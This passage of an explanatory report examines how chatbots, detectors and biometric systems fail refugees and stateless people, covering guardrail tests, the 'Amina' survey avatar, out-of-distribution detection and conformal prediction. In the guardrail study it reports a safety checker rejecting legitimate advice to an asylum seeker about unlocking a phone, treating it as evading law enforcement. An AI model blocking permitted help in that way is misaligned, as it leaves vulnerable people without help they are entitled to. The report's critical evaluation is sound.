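According to the IRC, the early pilots met its quality standards about 75 per cent of the time and raised staff productivity by nearly 70 per cent. If the IRC used these four standards, the 75 per cent figure is not an accuracy rate. It is also an average, which the IRC does not break down by language. Suppose a team that used to answer 100 questions a day now answers 170. At these rates, about 43 of the AI's drafts would be substandard, and tired staff would have to spot them among 127 acceptable ones.

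The IRC did not let the first version answer people alone. It continued the project by building a new platform for AI agents with narrower roles, more safety checks and an ability to recognise their own limits. Signpost planned to have a framework by May 2025 for deciding when AI could answer people directly. The IRC has since tried its agents in eight countries, letting them answer people directly in some places, and says "the jury is still out" on its current programmes. In July 2026 the IRC (2026) was still asking technology companies and donors to fund more such tools.

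A separate IRC chatbot for teachers in north-eastern Nigeria has grown from about 400 users to 4,700. This growth is good evidence that teachers find the chatbot convenient, but it doesn't show that its answers are correct.

Refugee Solidarity Network (2024) built a trial chatbot for refugees in Turkey. It found that LLMs could help people find information, but that safeguards against misuse had limited effect, support for less common languages was weaker, and the system took a lot of resources to build and maintain. It advised agencies to offer chatbots alongside other kinds of help.

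### Legal advice that assumes papers

A chatbot can handle a language well and still answer legal questions badly when the person asking has no legal status. Most guidance is written as if the reader has papers, with instructions to renew a passport at their embassy, bring a birth certificate or register their address. An LLM trained on such text may repeat it to someone it does not fit, such as a stateless person, who may have no embassy to go to.

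Pakzad and Nissani warn in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* that asylum seekers fleeing political persecution may face persecution, arrest or deportation if they contact their home country's embassy. A general-purpose safety filter would probably not flag advice to contact the embassy, because that advice is correct for most people abroad.

This is the concept shift described earlier, in which similar inputs have different correct answers. Someone asking a chatbot how to enrol a child in school may not mention that they lack permission to live in the country, because they fear being reported. Their question then gives no sign that the usual answer could expose them.

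Pakzad and Nissani tested three LLMs on 30 questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask, in English and in Farsi, a close relative of Dari. One of the researchers, a fluent Farsi speaker with experience of migration, scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe), and automatic checkers also scored them. The table shows the results for one checker, FlowJudge, averaged over English and Farsi versions of its instructions.

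| Model | Human score, English | Human score, Farsi | Checker's score, English | Checker's score, Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.93 | 3.66 | 4.36 | 4.60 |
| Mistral Small | 4.10 | 3.55 | 4.53 | 4.74 |

The human evaluator rated all three models worse in Farsi, while the checker rated two of them better in Farsi. An agency relying on this checker would have concluded that its Farsi speakers were getting better service. The differences are small and are based on one person's judgement. All three models are also well behind today's best, so an agency would need to repeat the test on the model it plans to use.

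The averages do not reflect how serious some failures were. When the researchers asked how long an Iranian in Milan had to appeal against a rejected asylum claim, the models answered around 15 and 30 days, and their English and Farsi answers were inconsistent. One checker, FlowJudge, called an answer factual and fully compliant even though it could not look up the law. Another, Glider, criticised an answer for misusing terms that did not appear in it.

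Checkers can also block legitimate help. When an asylum seeker asked whether they could refuse to unlock their phone for the Croatian authorities, a third checker rejected the answer, partly on the grounds that it explained how to evade law enforcement.

A better test would ask the chatbot the same question several times and change only the person's status, for example from citizen to recognised refugee to someone without permission to stay. Lawyers could then check whether the answers differ where the law treats these groups differently. The test should also include versions that omit the person's status, where the right response may be to ask about it or refer the person to a human adviser.

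### AI characters that speak for refugees

Some researchers have used an LLM to answer questions in place of refugees. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes a United Nations University experiment with "Amina", a video avatar of a fictional Sudanese woman in Chad's Metche refugee camp. Aid workers could question the avatar when a survey would be too slow or dangerous.

An AI agent collected surveys, reports, news, literature and social media posts about Sudanese refugees. When a user asked a question, the system retrieved the most relevant passages and an LLM turned them into an answer in Amina's voice. The researchers tested the system with 20 questions based on four surveys they had kept out of the collection. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among real refugees. Amina got 16 right, or 80 per cent.

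This result is much weaker than it looks. Twelve of the questions called for a yes or no, and "yes" was the most common answer to ten of them. A program that always answered "yes" would have got ten right, while Amina got eight. Amina answered "yes" to both questions where "no" was the most common answer. She said she had been to school, although 77 per cent of the women surveyed had not, and that her children had attended school in Sudan in 2023, although 54 per cent of households said theirs had not.

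The other eight questions were mostly multiple choice, and some repeated earlier ones. Two asked whether most of the refugees were women and children. On a question about dangers during the journey, Amina named three of the four options, and the researchers marked the answer correct because one of the three was the most common. Even if all 20 questions had been independent, the Wilson confidence interval for Amina's accuracy would be about 58 to 92 per cent.

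The scoring also rewards Amina for giving typical answers, though there may be no refugee who would give all of them. In one survey, 58 per cent of refugees had borrowed money. Amina said she had too and scored a point, but an agency that interviewed her instead of refugees would never hear from the 42 per cent who had not. Surveys of real people can reveal such differences, including those between people with and without papers. Albrecht cites research by Boelaert and colleagues, which found that LLMs' survey answers vary too little and match particular social groups poorly.

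The test also does not show that a model can stand in for people who are absent from its data. Aid agencies had studied the Sudanese refugees in Chad extensively, and Amina drew on dozens of documents about them. The character's answers included the figure that "nearly 90 per cent" of the camp's refugees were women and children, which sounds more like an agency report than something a neighbour would say. A harder test would have a model predict the answers of a group that no survey has covered, then survey that group and compare the results. Until someone does that, such a character is least trustworthy for groups that have not been surveyed, where an agency would most want to use it.

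Albrecht calls the experiment preliminary. He presents such characters mainly as a supplement to surveys, though he thinks they could replace surveys in high-risk situations. He recommends giving refugee-led organisations from Darfur the power to approve or change a character like Amina. He reports in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025) that aid workers and mediators at a workshop objected that refugees are "very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". A real refugee can also correct a question that makes no sense, or raise a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

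## Detecting that a user falls outside the training data

Software produces an answer to almost any input it can read, unless engineers add a check for unfamiliar inputs. The check scores each input and flags those beyond a cut-off. The system can then abstain, meaning it makes no decision and passes the case to another procedure.

Flagging a user as outside the training data can help only when the system would otherwise give a wrong answer with confidence. To find people who never reach the system or are turned away by a rule, an agency needs other evidence, such as population estimates and abandoned forms.

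### Five ways to score an input

Suppose a helpline routes calls with a model that identifies the caller's language, and that developers trained it only on Arabic, English and Swahili. For each call, the model calculates one number per language, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a language = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all three languages.

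The simplest score is the highest of these probabilities. Using it assumes that unfamiliar input will get a low score, which is often untrue. Suppose an Arabic call gets logits of 9, 2 and 1, while a Rohingya call gets 2, −5 and −6. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the formula gives both calls a 99.9 per cent probability of being Arabic.

The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits, which the probabilities discard:

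energy score = log(sum of exp(logit)).

The energy score is 9.0 for the Arabic call and 2.0 for the Rohingya one, so a cut-off of 5 would separate them. The general formula in *MM++* (2026) also has an adjustable constant, set to 1 here. The score relies on unfamiliar inputs producing small logits, which ordinary training does not ensure.

Distance scores use an earlier stage of the calculation, where the model has turned the call into a long list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a call's features, z, are from the average features of a language, μ:

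distance² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Here Σ records how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and an unrelated one has a standard deviation of 10, a gap of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance for the first and 0.25 for the second. The score is the distance to the nearest language. The method assumes that each language's calls form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. A newer version, *Mahalanobis++* (2025), first rescales every feature vector to the same length, which consistently improved detection in its tests on image models.

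The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the new call to the k-th closest training call, where k might be 10. It needs no assumption about the shape of the training data, but it assumes that calls with similar features are alike, and it requires the agency to keep the features of its training examples. *CORE* (2026) points out that with very long feature lists, a few training examples can become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of inputs. Outsiders then seem closer to the training data than they are.

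Developers can also train a second model to distinguish new inputs from training inputs. They label one set of recordings "training" and another "new", and the model learns to estimate the probability that a recording is new. Nobody has to transcribe the calls, so the new recordings take little work to prepare. But the agency must already have some new recordings, and the method relies on later callers from outside the training data resembling the callers in those recordings.

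### Unsure, unusual and new are different things

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that scores from an ordinary classifier cannot reliably detect inputs outside its training data, however engineers adjust them. Probabilities and logits measure how unsure the model is about which label to choose. It may be unsure about a muffled Arabic call even though its training data covers Arabic well, yet confident about a call in Rohingya, which the data lacks. Distance scores depend on features the model learned for separating its own classes, and those features may be useless for recognising anything else.

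Researchers trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs, which it had never needed to distinguish from cats. The Mahalanobis distance, used to score how unusual each image was, rated a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. In another test, a language model was 96 per cent accurate at judging how two sentences from one dataset were related. A cut-off on uncertainty-based scores that accepted 95 per cent of familiar inputs also accepted more than 92 per cent of inputs from each of two other datasets.

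Adding an "anything else" class helps only if its examples resemble the outsiders that appear later. Li and colleagues trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### How well current detectors work

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared detectors under the same protocol on models that classify everyday photographs. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images detected when the cut-off also flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-100 contains very small photographs in 100 categories.

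| Score | ImageNet, 11 models | CIFAR-100, 6 models |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 39% | 18% |
| Energy | 37% | 19% |
| Nearest neighbour | 43% | 24% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 54% | 27% |
| VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own score | 58% | 27% |

Even the best detection score missed about two fifths of the outsiders on ImageNet and nearly three quarters on CIFAR-100. The figures for the nearest-neighbour method overstate its performance, because the researchers chose its setting using the test images. Outsiders that resembled the training categories were harder to detect. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ detected 66 per cent of the very different images but only 36 per cent of the similar ones. A person from an unrepresented group is likely to be one of these harder cases, because their face or household record has much in common with everybody else's.

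Lee and Kang also tested detectors trained on examples of outsiders. On ImageNet, a simple detector missed 5 per cent of outsiders when they were new images from a collection it had trained on, and 35 per cent when they came from a collection it had never seen. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 26 and 80 per cent. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. A supplier who trains a detector on Rohingya recordings and tests it on other Rohingya recordings has therefore shown little about how it will handle Tigrinya. A better test is to leave each language out of training in turn and test the detector on that language.

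An agency also cannot rely on buying the top-ranked detector, because how well a detector works depends on the model it is used with. The energy score ranged from almost useless to good across the 11 ImageNet models. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), replacing only the underlying model changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 settings. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that the match between detector and model mattered far more than the choice of either alone.

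None of these tests concerned people. In tables of personal data, a detector may also flag someone just for being a new individual, even if their case is of a familiar kind. *CCD* (2026) found this bias in models that make predictions from tables. Most applicants to an aid agency are new individuals, so such a detector could flag many of them needlessly.

### What a flag means when outsiders are rare

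Suppose 200 of a service's 10,000 users are outside the training distribution. A detector catches 80 per cent of them, which is much better than the results above, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the training distribution | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Inside it | 9,800 | 490 | 9,310 |
| Total | 10,000 | 650 | 9,350 |

Only 160 of the 650 flagged people, or about one in four, are true cases, and the detector misses another 40. If each review takes ten minutes, staff will spend 108 hours reviewing all 650. With the 54 per cent catch rate of Mahalanobis++, the detector would flag 598 people, catching 108 true cases and missing 92.

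The same detector's flags would be right far more often if more users were outside the distribution. With 2,000 such users among the 10,000, it would again catch 80 per cent of them, or 1,600, and wrongly flag 400 others, so four in five flags would be right. A supplier's figure for how often flags are right therefore means little without the share of test users who were outside the distribution.

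An agency can also work backwards from the number of flags to estimate how many outsiders it has:

share outside = (share flagged − false flag rate) / (catch rate − false flag rate).

In the example, this is (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 2 per cent. But if the false flag rate has risen to 6 per cent, the same 650 flags imply that only 0.7 per cent of users are outsiders. If instead the catch rate is 54 per cent, they imply 3.1 per cent. A sudden rise in flags at one site is therefore a good reason to send someone there, but it doesn't give a reliable count of outsiders.

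The model may also answer correctly for some of the 160 people, even if they fall outside the training distribution. Reviewers should record whether each original answer was wrong, because otherwise the agency won't know whether the flags find errors.

### Signals for speech tools and chatbots

A chatbot does not choose its answers from a short list of classes, but its operator can check the language of a message, the documents used to produce an answer and the consistency of the answer.

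A language identifier can stop a message before a chatbot misreads it. But the identifier's own training data is also limited, as the helpline example shows. An identifier trained without Rohingya may label it as Bengali with high confidence. The identifier needs an "unknown" result, and the agency should test it on languages it wasn't trained to recognize. Short messages and those that mix languages are particularly hard to classify.

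Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer. The software turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages closest to the question. If the best match scores below a cut-off, the collection probably has nothing relevant, and the chatbot can refer the person to staff. This method is better at detecting missing topics than missing people. For example, a stateless man's question about renewing a travel document may closely match a page about passports, even though he cannot obtain one.

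The operator can also ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree in meaning. Suppose a model, asked about an appeal deadline, says "15 days" half the time and "30 days" the other half. The chance that five independent answers all agree is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6 per cent, so the check will usually expose the problem. If the model gives the same wrong deadline 90 per cent of the time, all five answers will agree on it 59 per cent of the time. The check can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, which can happen when it learned the mistake from its training text.

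### Conformal prediction

The scores above do not guarantee how often the system will be right. Conformal prediction adds such a guarantee by setting a cut-off using cases that have known answers and were not used in training. The system then gives a range or list of possible answers instead of a single one, and this should include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent.

If the software estimates age, for example, the agency runs it on 99 held-out people whose ages are known and ranks the sizes of the errors from smallest to largest. For 90 per cent coverage with n held-out people, it picks the error at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, which here is the 90th. If that error is 5 years, the software reports each new person's age as its estimate plus or minus 5 years. When a new person's error is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places,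 so it has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th error.

This method works with any model, because a poor model produces wide ranges. But it requires new people to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning roughly that they could have been drawn from the same pool, which is not true of undocumented teenagers and visa applicants.

The coverage guarantee is also weaker than it sounds when there are few possible answers. Software that sorts people into adults and children can return "adult", "child" or both. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, point out that a system can achieve 90 per cent coverage by returning both options for 90 per cent of cases and a single wrong answer for the rest. Every definite answer would then be wrong. An agency that acts only on definite answers needs a separate limit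 on how often those are wrong.

### How 90 per cent can hide 41 per cent

Coverage is an average over everyone. If a system covers 91 per cent of a majority that makes up 98 per cent of users, and 41 per cent of a minority that makes up the other 2 per cent, its overall coverage is

0.98 × 91% + 0.02 × 41% = 90%.

The promise is kept, although the system fails most of the minority. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, give a formula for the largest possible shortfall in a group that makes up a share π of the population, when a share α of all cases is left uncovered:

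largest shortfall = α × (1 − π) / π.

If overall coverage is 90 per cent, coverage for a group that makes up half the population can be as low as 80 per cent. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population or less, such as a 2 per cent minority, it can be zero.

Zhong and colleagues also checked how often this happens in forecasts for Alzheimer's patients. In 57 of 68 combinations of high-risk group, model and target, a standard method covered the group less often than intended, even though overall coverage was at the intended level. The shortfall averaged 6.1 points for patients with severe disease or high genetic risk and was about zero for groups defined by age, sex, race or education. Poor coverage therefore depended on whether the model made unusually large errors for a group, as well as on whether the group was a minority.

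Small groups have too few cases for the obvious remedy, a separate cut-off for each group. A cut-off set at the largest of n held-out errors covers a new member of the group with probability n/(n + 1), so four cases can deliver at most 80 per cent coverage, and 95 per cent coverage requires at least 19. Zhong and colleagues aimed for 95 per cent coverage for patients with two copies of a high-risk gene variant. The general cut-off covered 96 per cent of these patients' visits, but the group's own cut-off covered only 58 per cent. Reusing the data more efficiently, and not letting the group's cut-off fall below the general one, raised its coverage to 93 per cent.

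Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, got similar results with an American opinion survey of 4,591 people in 12 groups. Overall coverage was about 90 per cent, but the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups in each test averaged 13.5 points. Giving each group its own cut-off widened the gap to 14.7 points, and blending these cut-offs with the general one narrowed it only to 13.3. Much of the gap is probably due to chance, since some groups had only about 30 people in each test. Averaged over 100 tests, the groups' coverage ranged from 87 to 92 per cent.

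*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that no method can guarantee coverage for every kind of person without further assumptions about the data, unless its ranges are infinitely wide on average. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people made decisions using prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers. Equalising coverage across groups made outcomes less equal. The paper proposes equalising the length of the lists instead, which produced smaller differences between groups.

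### Reweighting for a known shift

If an agency knows how its users differ from the held-out people, it can give more weight to the held-out people who resemble its users. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this remedy. Each held-out case gets the weight

w = share of such people among users / share of such people among held-out cases.

The agency then looks for the error below which 90 per cent of the total weight lies, instead of 90 per cent of the cases.

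*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) uses the example of a group that makes up 0.05 per cent of the original data but about 1 per cent of users. Each member gets a weight of about 21. Among 10,000 held-out cases, the group would have five members, who would count as 105 people. The overall result would still be fairly stable, because the other 9,995 cases barely change in weight. But all the information about the group would come from those five people, and one unusual person among them would count 21 times.

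In practice, nobody has a table of such shares for every combination of characteristics. The model that distinguishes new inputs from training inputs can supply the weights:

w = (number of old examples / number of new examples) × η / (1 − η).

With equal numbers of old and new examples, a person whose probability of being new (η) is estimated by the model at 50 per cent gets a weight of 1. The weight rises to 19 at 95 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. Small errors in η near 100 per cent therefore change the weights greatly, and the coverage guarantee is exact only if the weights are exact.

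The formula gives an ever larger weight as η approaches 100 per cent, but if the held-out data contain nobody from a group, there is no case to apply it to. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) identifies new cases that have no counterpart in the old data and gives no guarantee for them. In tests on predicting the properties of molecules, it more than halved the gap between guaranteed and actual coverage. A helpline could similarly keep the guarantee for Arabic speakers and abstain on Rohingya calls, which would avoid making a false one but would not help the Rohingya callers.

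Collecting new cases with known answers is the more reliable remedy. When Mehrtens and colleagues applied a tumour-detection model to images from other clinics, its coverage fell below the promised level. Resetting the cut-off with 1,000 labelled images from those clinics restored the coverage.

### People whose data look ordinary

Except for collecting new labelled cases, every method so far works only when a person's inputs look different from the training data. In the camp where an agency gave every family a metal roof, each household's record looks like a normal village record, so no score would flag it. A chatbot question that omits the person's immigration status also looks ordinary. Photographs of two strangers can produce a false match even when the image quality is excellent.

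*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains why this is a particular problem for tabular data. Detectors designed for images assume that the link between an input and its label is stable, since a dog still looks like a dog in a new set of photographs. But the link between people's circumstances and their behaviour can change, as it did with shopping during the COVID-19 pandemic.

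Since the inputs don't show the change, the agency has to find out the right answers for some people the detector did not flag. It should choose them at random, because staff will tend to pick cases that already look odd. By the earlier rule for error-free tests, 59 correct answers in a row are enough to rule out an error rate above 5 per cent. The agency should draw a separate sample for each site or group it is worried about.

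### Proofs that detection can be impossible

Fang (2024) proves in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in several general settings, no algorithm can learn to reliably detect inputs from outside the training population using only examples from inside it. One reason is that if some inputs could come from either population, such as a photograph of a 17-year-old who looks 20, no detector can sort them without error.

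*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can remain impossible even when the populations do not overlap. Infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of training examples, so an input that falls between two examples could be on either side of the true boundary.

Fang also notes that the conditions behind some of the impossibility proofs may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is learnable if a gap of known width separates insiders from outsiders. The detector can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and flag the rest, which is the nearest-neighbour method with k set to 1. With enough examples, it will wrongly flag few insiders.

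This reply is convincing for some tasks. Spoken Rohingya and spoken English, for example, are probably far apart, given suitable features. The reply is much less convincing for faces, ages or household records, where people from a missing group are mixed in with everyone else. It also requires knowing how wide the gap is, which an agency cannot measure without examples of the missing group.

### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

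Letting a model decline to answer when it is unsure usually raises average accuracy, but it can also widen the gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. On one text dataset, they let the model skip the half of the cases it was least confident about. Accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more.

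A model can be confidently wrong when it has learned a shortcut. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It will then confidently miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who may be the ones nobody has treated yet. Raising the confidence cut-off removes uncertain answers, including many correct ones, and leaves these mistakes in place.

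Abstention can also leave some groups with fewer answers. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) set three image models to answer about 80 per cent of the time on photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds. They measured confidence by the margin, the gap between the two highest logits. The least-answered group got answers 13 to 22 percentage points less often than the average. Using the highest logit instead cut this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but the error rate among answered photographs rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, the same switch raised the error rate in the worst-served group by 5 to 7 points and did not narrow the shortfall for one of the models.

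Sahoo and colleagues suggest adopting a new confidence score only if it does better than one with random noise added. Adding noise also evens out who gets an answer, because the noise is unrelated to group membership, but it lets through more mistakes. On the second dataset, the highest logit failed this check for one of the three models.

Jones and colleagues' remedy is to train the model for similar accuracy across groups before letting it abstain. When they did this, abstention improved accuracy for every group. But this method requires training data that records each person's group, and few datasets record who is stateless.

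*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a different rule, under which a system abstains only when the data give enough evidence to reject both possible answers. This avoids penalising a group merely for being small, but it also means that a group with very little data will usually get an answer, even when little evidence supports it.

Limiting each group's error rate does not solve the problem either. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns that when every group has the same error limit, a group for which the model makes more errors will get fewer answers. Agencies should therefore monitor both how often each group gets an answer and how often those answers are wrong.

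### Checks on groups of users

A pattern across many users can reveal a problem that no single input shows. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) developed an alarm called CALD for models that make predictions from tables. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own answers on a batch of 128 new cases while staying right about a set of known cases. These aims conflict if the new cases resemble the known ones, but the model can achieve both if they differ, so an unusually low error on the known cases triggers the alarm.

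The researchers compared CALD with 15 other detectors on 14 datasets, half of them tables and half images or text. On six of the seven datasets where accuracy fell substantially, the better of CALD's two versions raised an alarm for at least 99 per cent of batches. It was less reliable when a change was harmless, and on two datasets it almost always raised a false alarm. Several older detectors did so on most of the harmless changes. These results slightly overstate CALD's performance because the researchers tuned one setting using data from the changed populations, although a fixed setting gave similar results on average.

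The alarm does not cover changes in how inputs relate to answers. It could also miss a small group. If 2 per cent of users fall outside the training data, a batch of 128 will include only two or three of them on average. Sorting users into batches by site, language or referral route makes such a group easier to detect.

An agency can check for people outside the training data without a new algorithm by comparing how widely a model's predictions vary now with how widely they varied in its original test. The poverty model that UNHCR helped to test produced predictions for displaced people that clustered near the average of its old training data. If predictions for a new camp span 5 points when earlier predictions spanned 20, either the camp's residents are unusually alike or the model cannot distinguish between them. The agency can find out which by interviewing a few households.

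Counting retries separately for each attempt, as in the earlier fingerprint example, can reveal people whom a scanner keeps rejecting. For a chatbot, the equivalent is a user rephrasing the same question several times.

Abandoned forms can show which requirements stop people from applying. Suppose 1,000 people start a five-page online application. If 30 leave on each of four pages but 250 leave on the page that requires a national ID number, that requirement is the likely cause. Some may only have gone to look for their card, so the agency should check how many come back. It should also ask people without papers to try the form while a staff member watches.

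None of these records includes people who never came. To find them, the agency has to compare its users with a population estimate from outside the system. In the town described earlier, the food programme had 600 people on its list and estimates of the displaced population ranged from 1,500 to 2,100, so it was reaching 29 to 40 per cent of them. The comparison is more useful when broken down by sex, age, language and district, since an adequate total can hide a district that nobody comes from. The comparison is worthless if the estimate comes from the same register the system uses.

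### Which signal reveals which loss

| Signal | Point of loss it can reveal | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability or energy score | Confident error | Outsiders about whom the model is sure |
| Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance | Confident error | Outsiders whose features look familiar |
| Model that distinguishes new from training inputs | Confident error | Groups unlike its own "new" examples |
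| Language identification | Confident error | Languages it mistakes for one on its list |
| Failed document retrieval | Confident error | Questions that match a page written for someone else |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | Confident error | Mistakes that the model repeats every time |
| Bunched predictions | Confident error | Small groups within a varied population |
| Random checks of unflagged cases | Confident error | Groups too small to appear in the sample |
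| Share of each group that gets no answer | Rule refusal | People whose group nobody has recorded |
| Retry counts | Rule refusal at capture; confident error at matching | People who give up after one attempt |
| Abandoned forms | Rule refusal | People who heard about the rule and never started |
| Comparison with an outside population estimate | Non-arrival | People missing from the estimate too |

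## Deciding what happens to people the system cannot judge

When a scanner fails to match someone, or a detector flags them as unfamiliar, the agency still has to decide what happens to that person that day. It can accept them provisionally, try another biometric or another kind of evidence, refer them to a member of staff, or refuse them. If there is no other procedure, they are refused by default. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns against assuming that systems will refer unusual cases to people. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may proceed if it has no mechanism for referring the case.

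### Comparing the costs

Provisional acceptance means serving the person now and checking later. The UK Home Office's promise to treat uncertain cases as children is an example.

A second method of identification helps only if it works for the people who failed the first. The data brief *Aadhaar Enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi* reports that one-time passwords failed 18 per cent of the time in the city's ration shops, compared with 0.5 per cent for fingerprints and 2 per cent for iris scans. At that rate, 18 of every 100 people who tried a password after their fingerprint failed would still leave without rations.

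A simple rule can help an agency choose. Let p be the probability that a person who failed the check is entitled, H the harm of wrongly refusing them, C the cost of wrongly accepting someone who is not entitled, and R the cost of a review. Reviewers also make mistakes, so let a be the share of entitled people they refuse and b the share of others they accept. The expected costs per person are:

- refuse: p × H
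- accept: (1 − p) × C
- review: R + p × a × H + (1 − p) × b × C

Suppose a monthly food ration is worth $20, so C is 20. The agency puts the harm of a missed ration at $100, because the family may go hungry or into debt. A review costs $5, and reviewers refuse 4 per cent of entitled people and accept 20 per cent of people who are not entitled. Of the 200 people who fail the fingerprint check each month, 190 are entitled, so p is 95 per cent.

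| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.95 × 100 | $95 |
| Accept | 0.05 × 20 | $1 |
| Review | 5 + 0.95 × 0.04 × 100 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 20 | $9 |

Accepting everyone costs by far the least. The $100 value for the harm of a missed ration is a guess, but refusing would cost less than accepting only if that harm were below about $1.05.

The cost of a wrong acceptance, C, matters more. If a single acceptance entitled someone to rations indefinitely, C would grow every month, and review would become cheaper than acceptance once C passed $220, or the cost of 11 rations. The agency can therefore give the person this month's food and finish the review within a few months.

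An agency cannot get p, the share of people failing the check who are entitled, from the false non-match rate, because that rate covers only entitled people. At the food desk described in the first section, the system rejected 98 entitled people and 999 of the 1,000 who tried to collect on somebody else's record, so only 9 per cent of the people it rejected were entitled. With p at 9 per cent and the other numbers unchanged, accepting costs about $18 per person, while refusing and reviewing each cost about $9. An agency can estimate p by investigating a random sample of people who failed. It should repeat the estimate, since impostors may start failing on purpose once they learn that failure leads to acceptance.

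The agency should compare only options that are legal. International law forbids sending refugees back to persecution, for example, however much money that would save.

### What makes a fallback work

India's rule is that no one may be denied a benefit because of a failed match, and a UIDAI circular on handling exceptions has supported this since 2017. Ration shops have not always followed the rule.

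The Indian news site Scroll reported on Aziz, a ration dealer 60 kilometres from Ajmer. His biometric device found no match for about 200 people, even after he had tried all ten fingers on ten different days. He used the manual override to give them grain and noted each case in a register. The following month, the state food department ordered all 1,145 ration dealers to distribute grain only through the biometric device, so he was no longer allowed to use the override.

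Staff at the point of service need the authority to override the system, and they must not be penalized for using it. A dealer whose next delivery depends on recorded fingerprint matches has a reason to turn away people whose fingerprints don't match, as in Jharkhand and Nagaland. The stock accounts should therefore treat an override as an ordinary sale.

The fallback procedure must not require what the person lacks. Factly, an Indian data journalism site, wrote in 2017 that the paperwork required under various official notifications made the new exception procedure "easier said than done". A signature can also be a barrier, as it would have been for some of the people Ngullie interviewed. The best test is to ask someone with no papers, no phone and little schooling to complete the procedure.

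People who repeatedly fail authentication need a standing exception so that they don't have to prove the problem again every month. In Andhra Pradesh, 94,030 ration cards failed authentication in December 2017, and 5,264 failed in both November and December, according to *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh*. People who enrol without biometrics under an official exception may still have trouble collecting benefits later. *Aadhaar Failures* points out that it is unclear how they are supposed to authenticate.

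A review also needs a deadline. *Aadhaar Failures* describes Dukhni Devi, who had been waiting for 13 months since submitting her paperwork. The agency should provisionally accept people and give them the service until the review is finished, even if it misses the deadline, because otherwise it saves money by being slow.

Finally, staff should record every refusal, including the reason, the evidence the person offered, who decided, and whether the person eventually received the service. Policy Circle, an Indian policy site, reports that nobody systematically tracks how often people use India's exception procedures or what happens to them. A record of refusals would show how many people lost a benefit, which can't be worked out from the site's count of 20.3 million failed authentications a month.

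In the US, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) already require identity providers to document how they support applicants who lack enough evidence and how they handle exceptions and errors. Agencies in other countries could ask their suppliers for the same document.

### Whether reviewers correct the system

Referring a case to a person helps only if that person catches the system's mistakes. Escobar-Planas and Hupont tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. Participants were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, which is more worrying for stateless and displaced people. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

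Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers. The European Union paper on oversight cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

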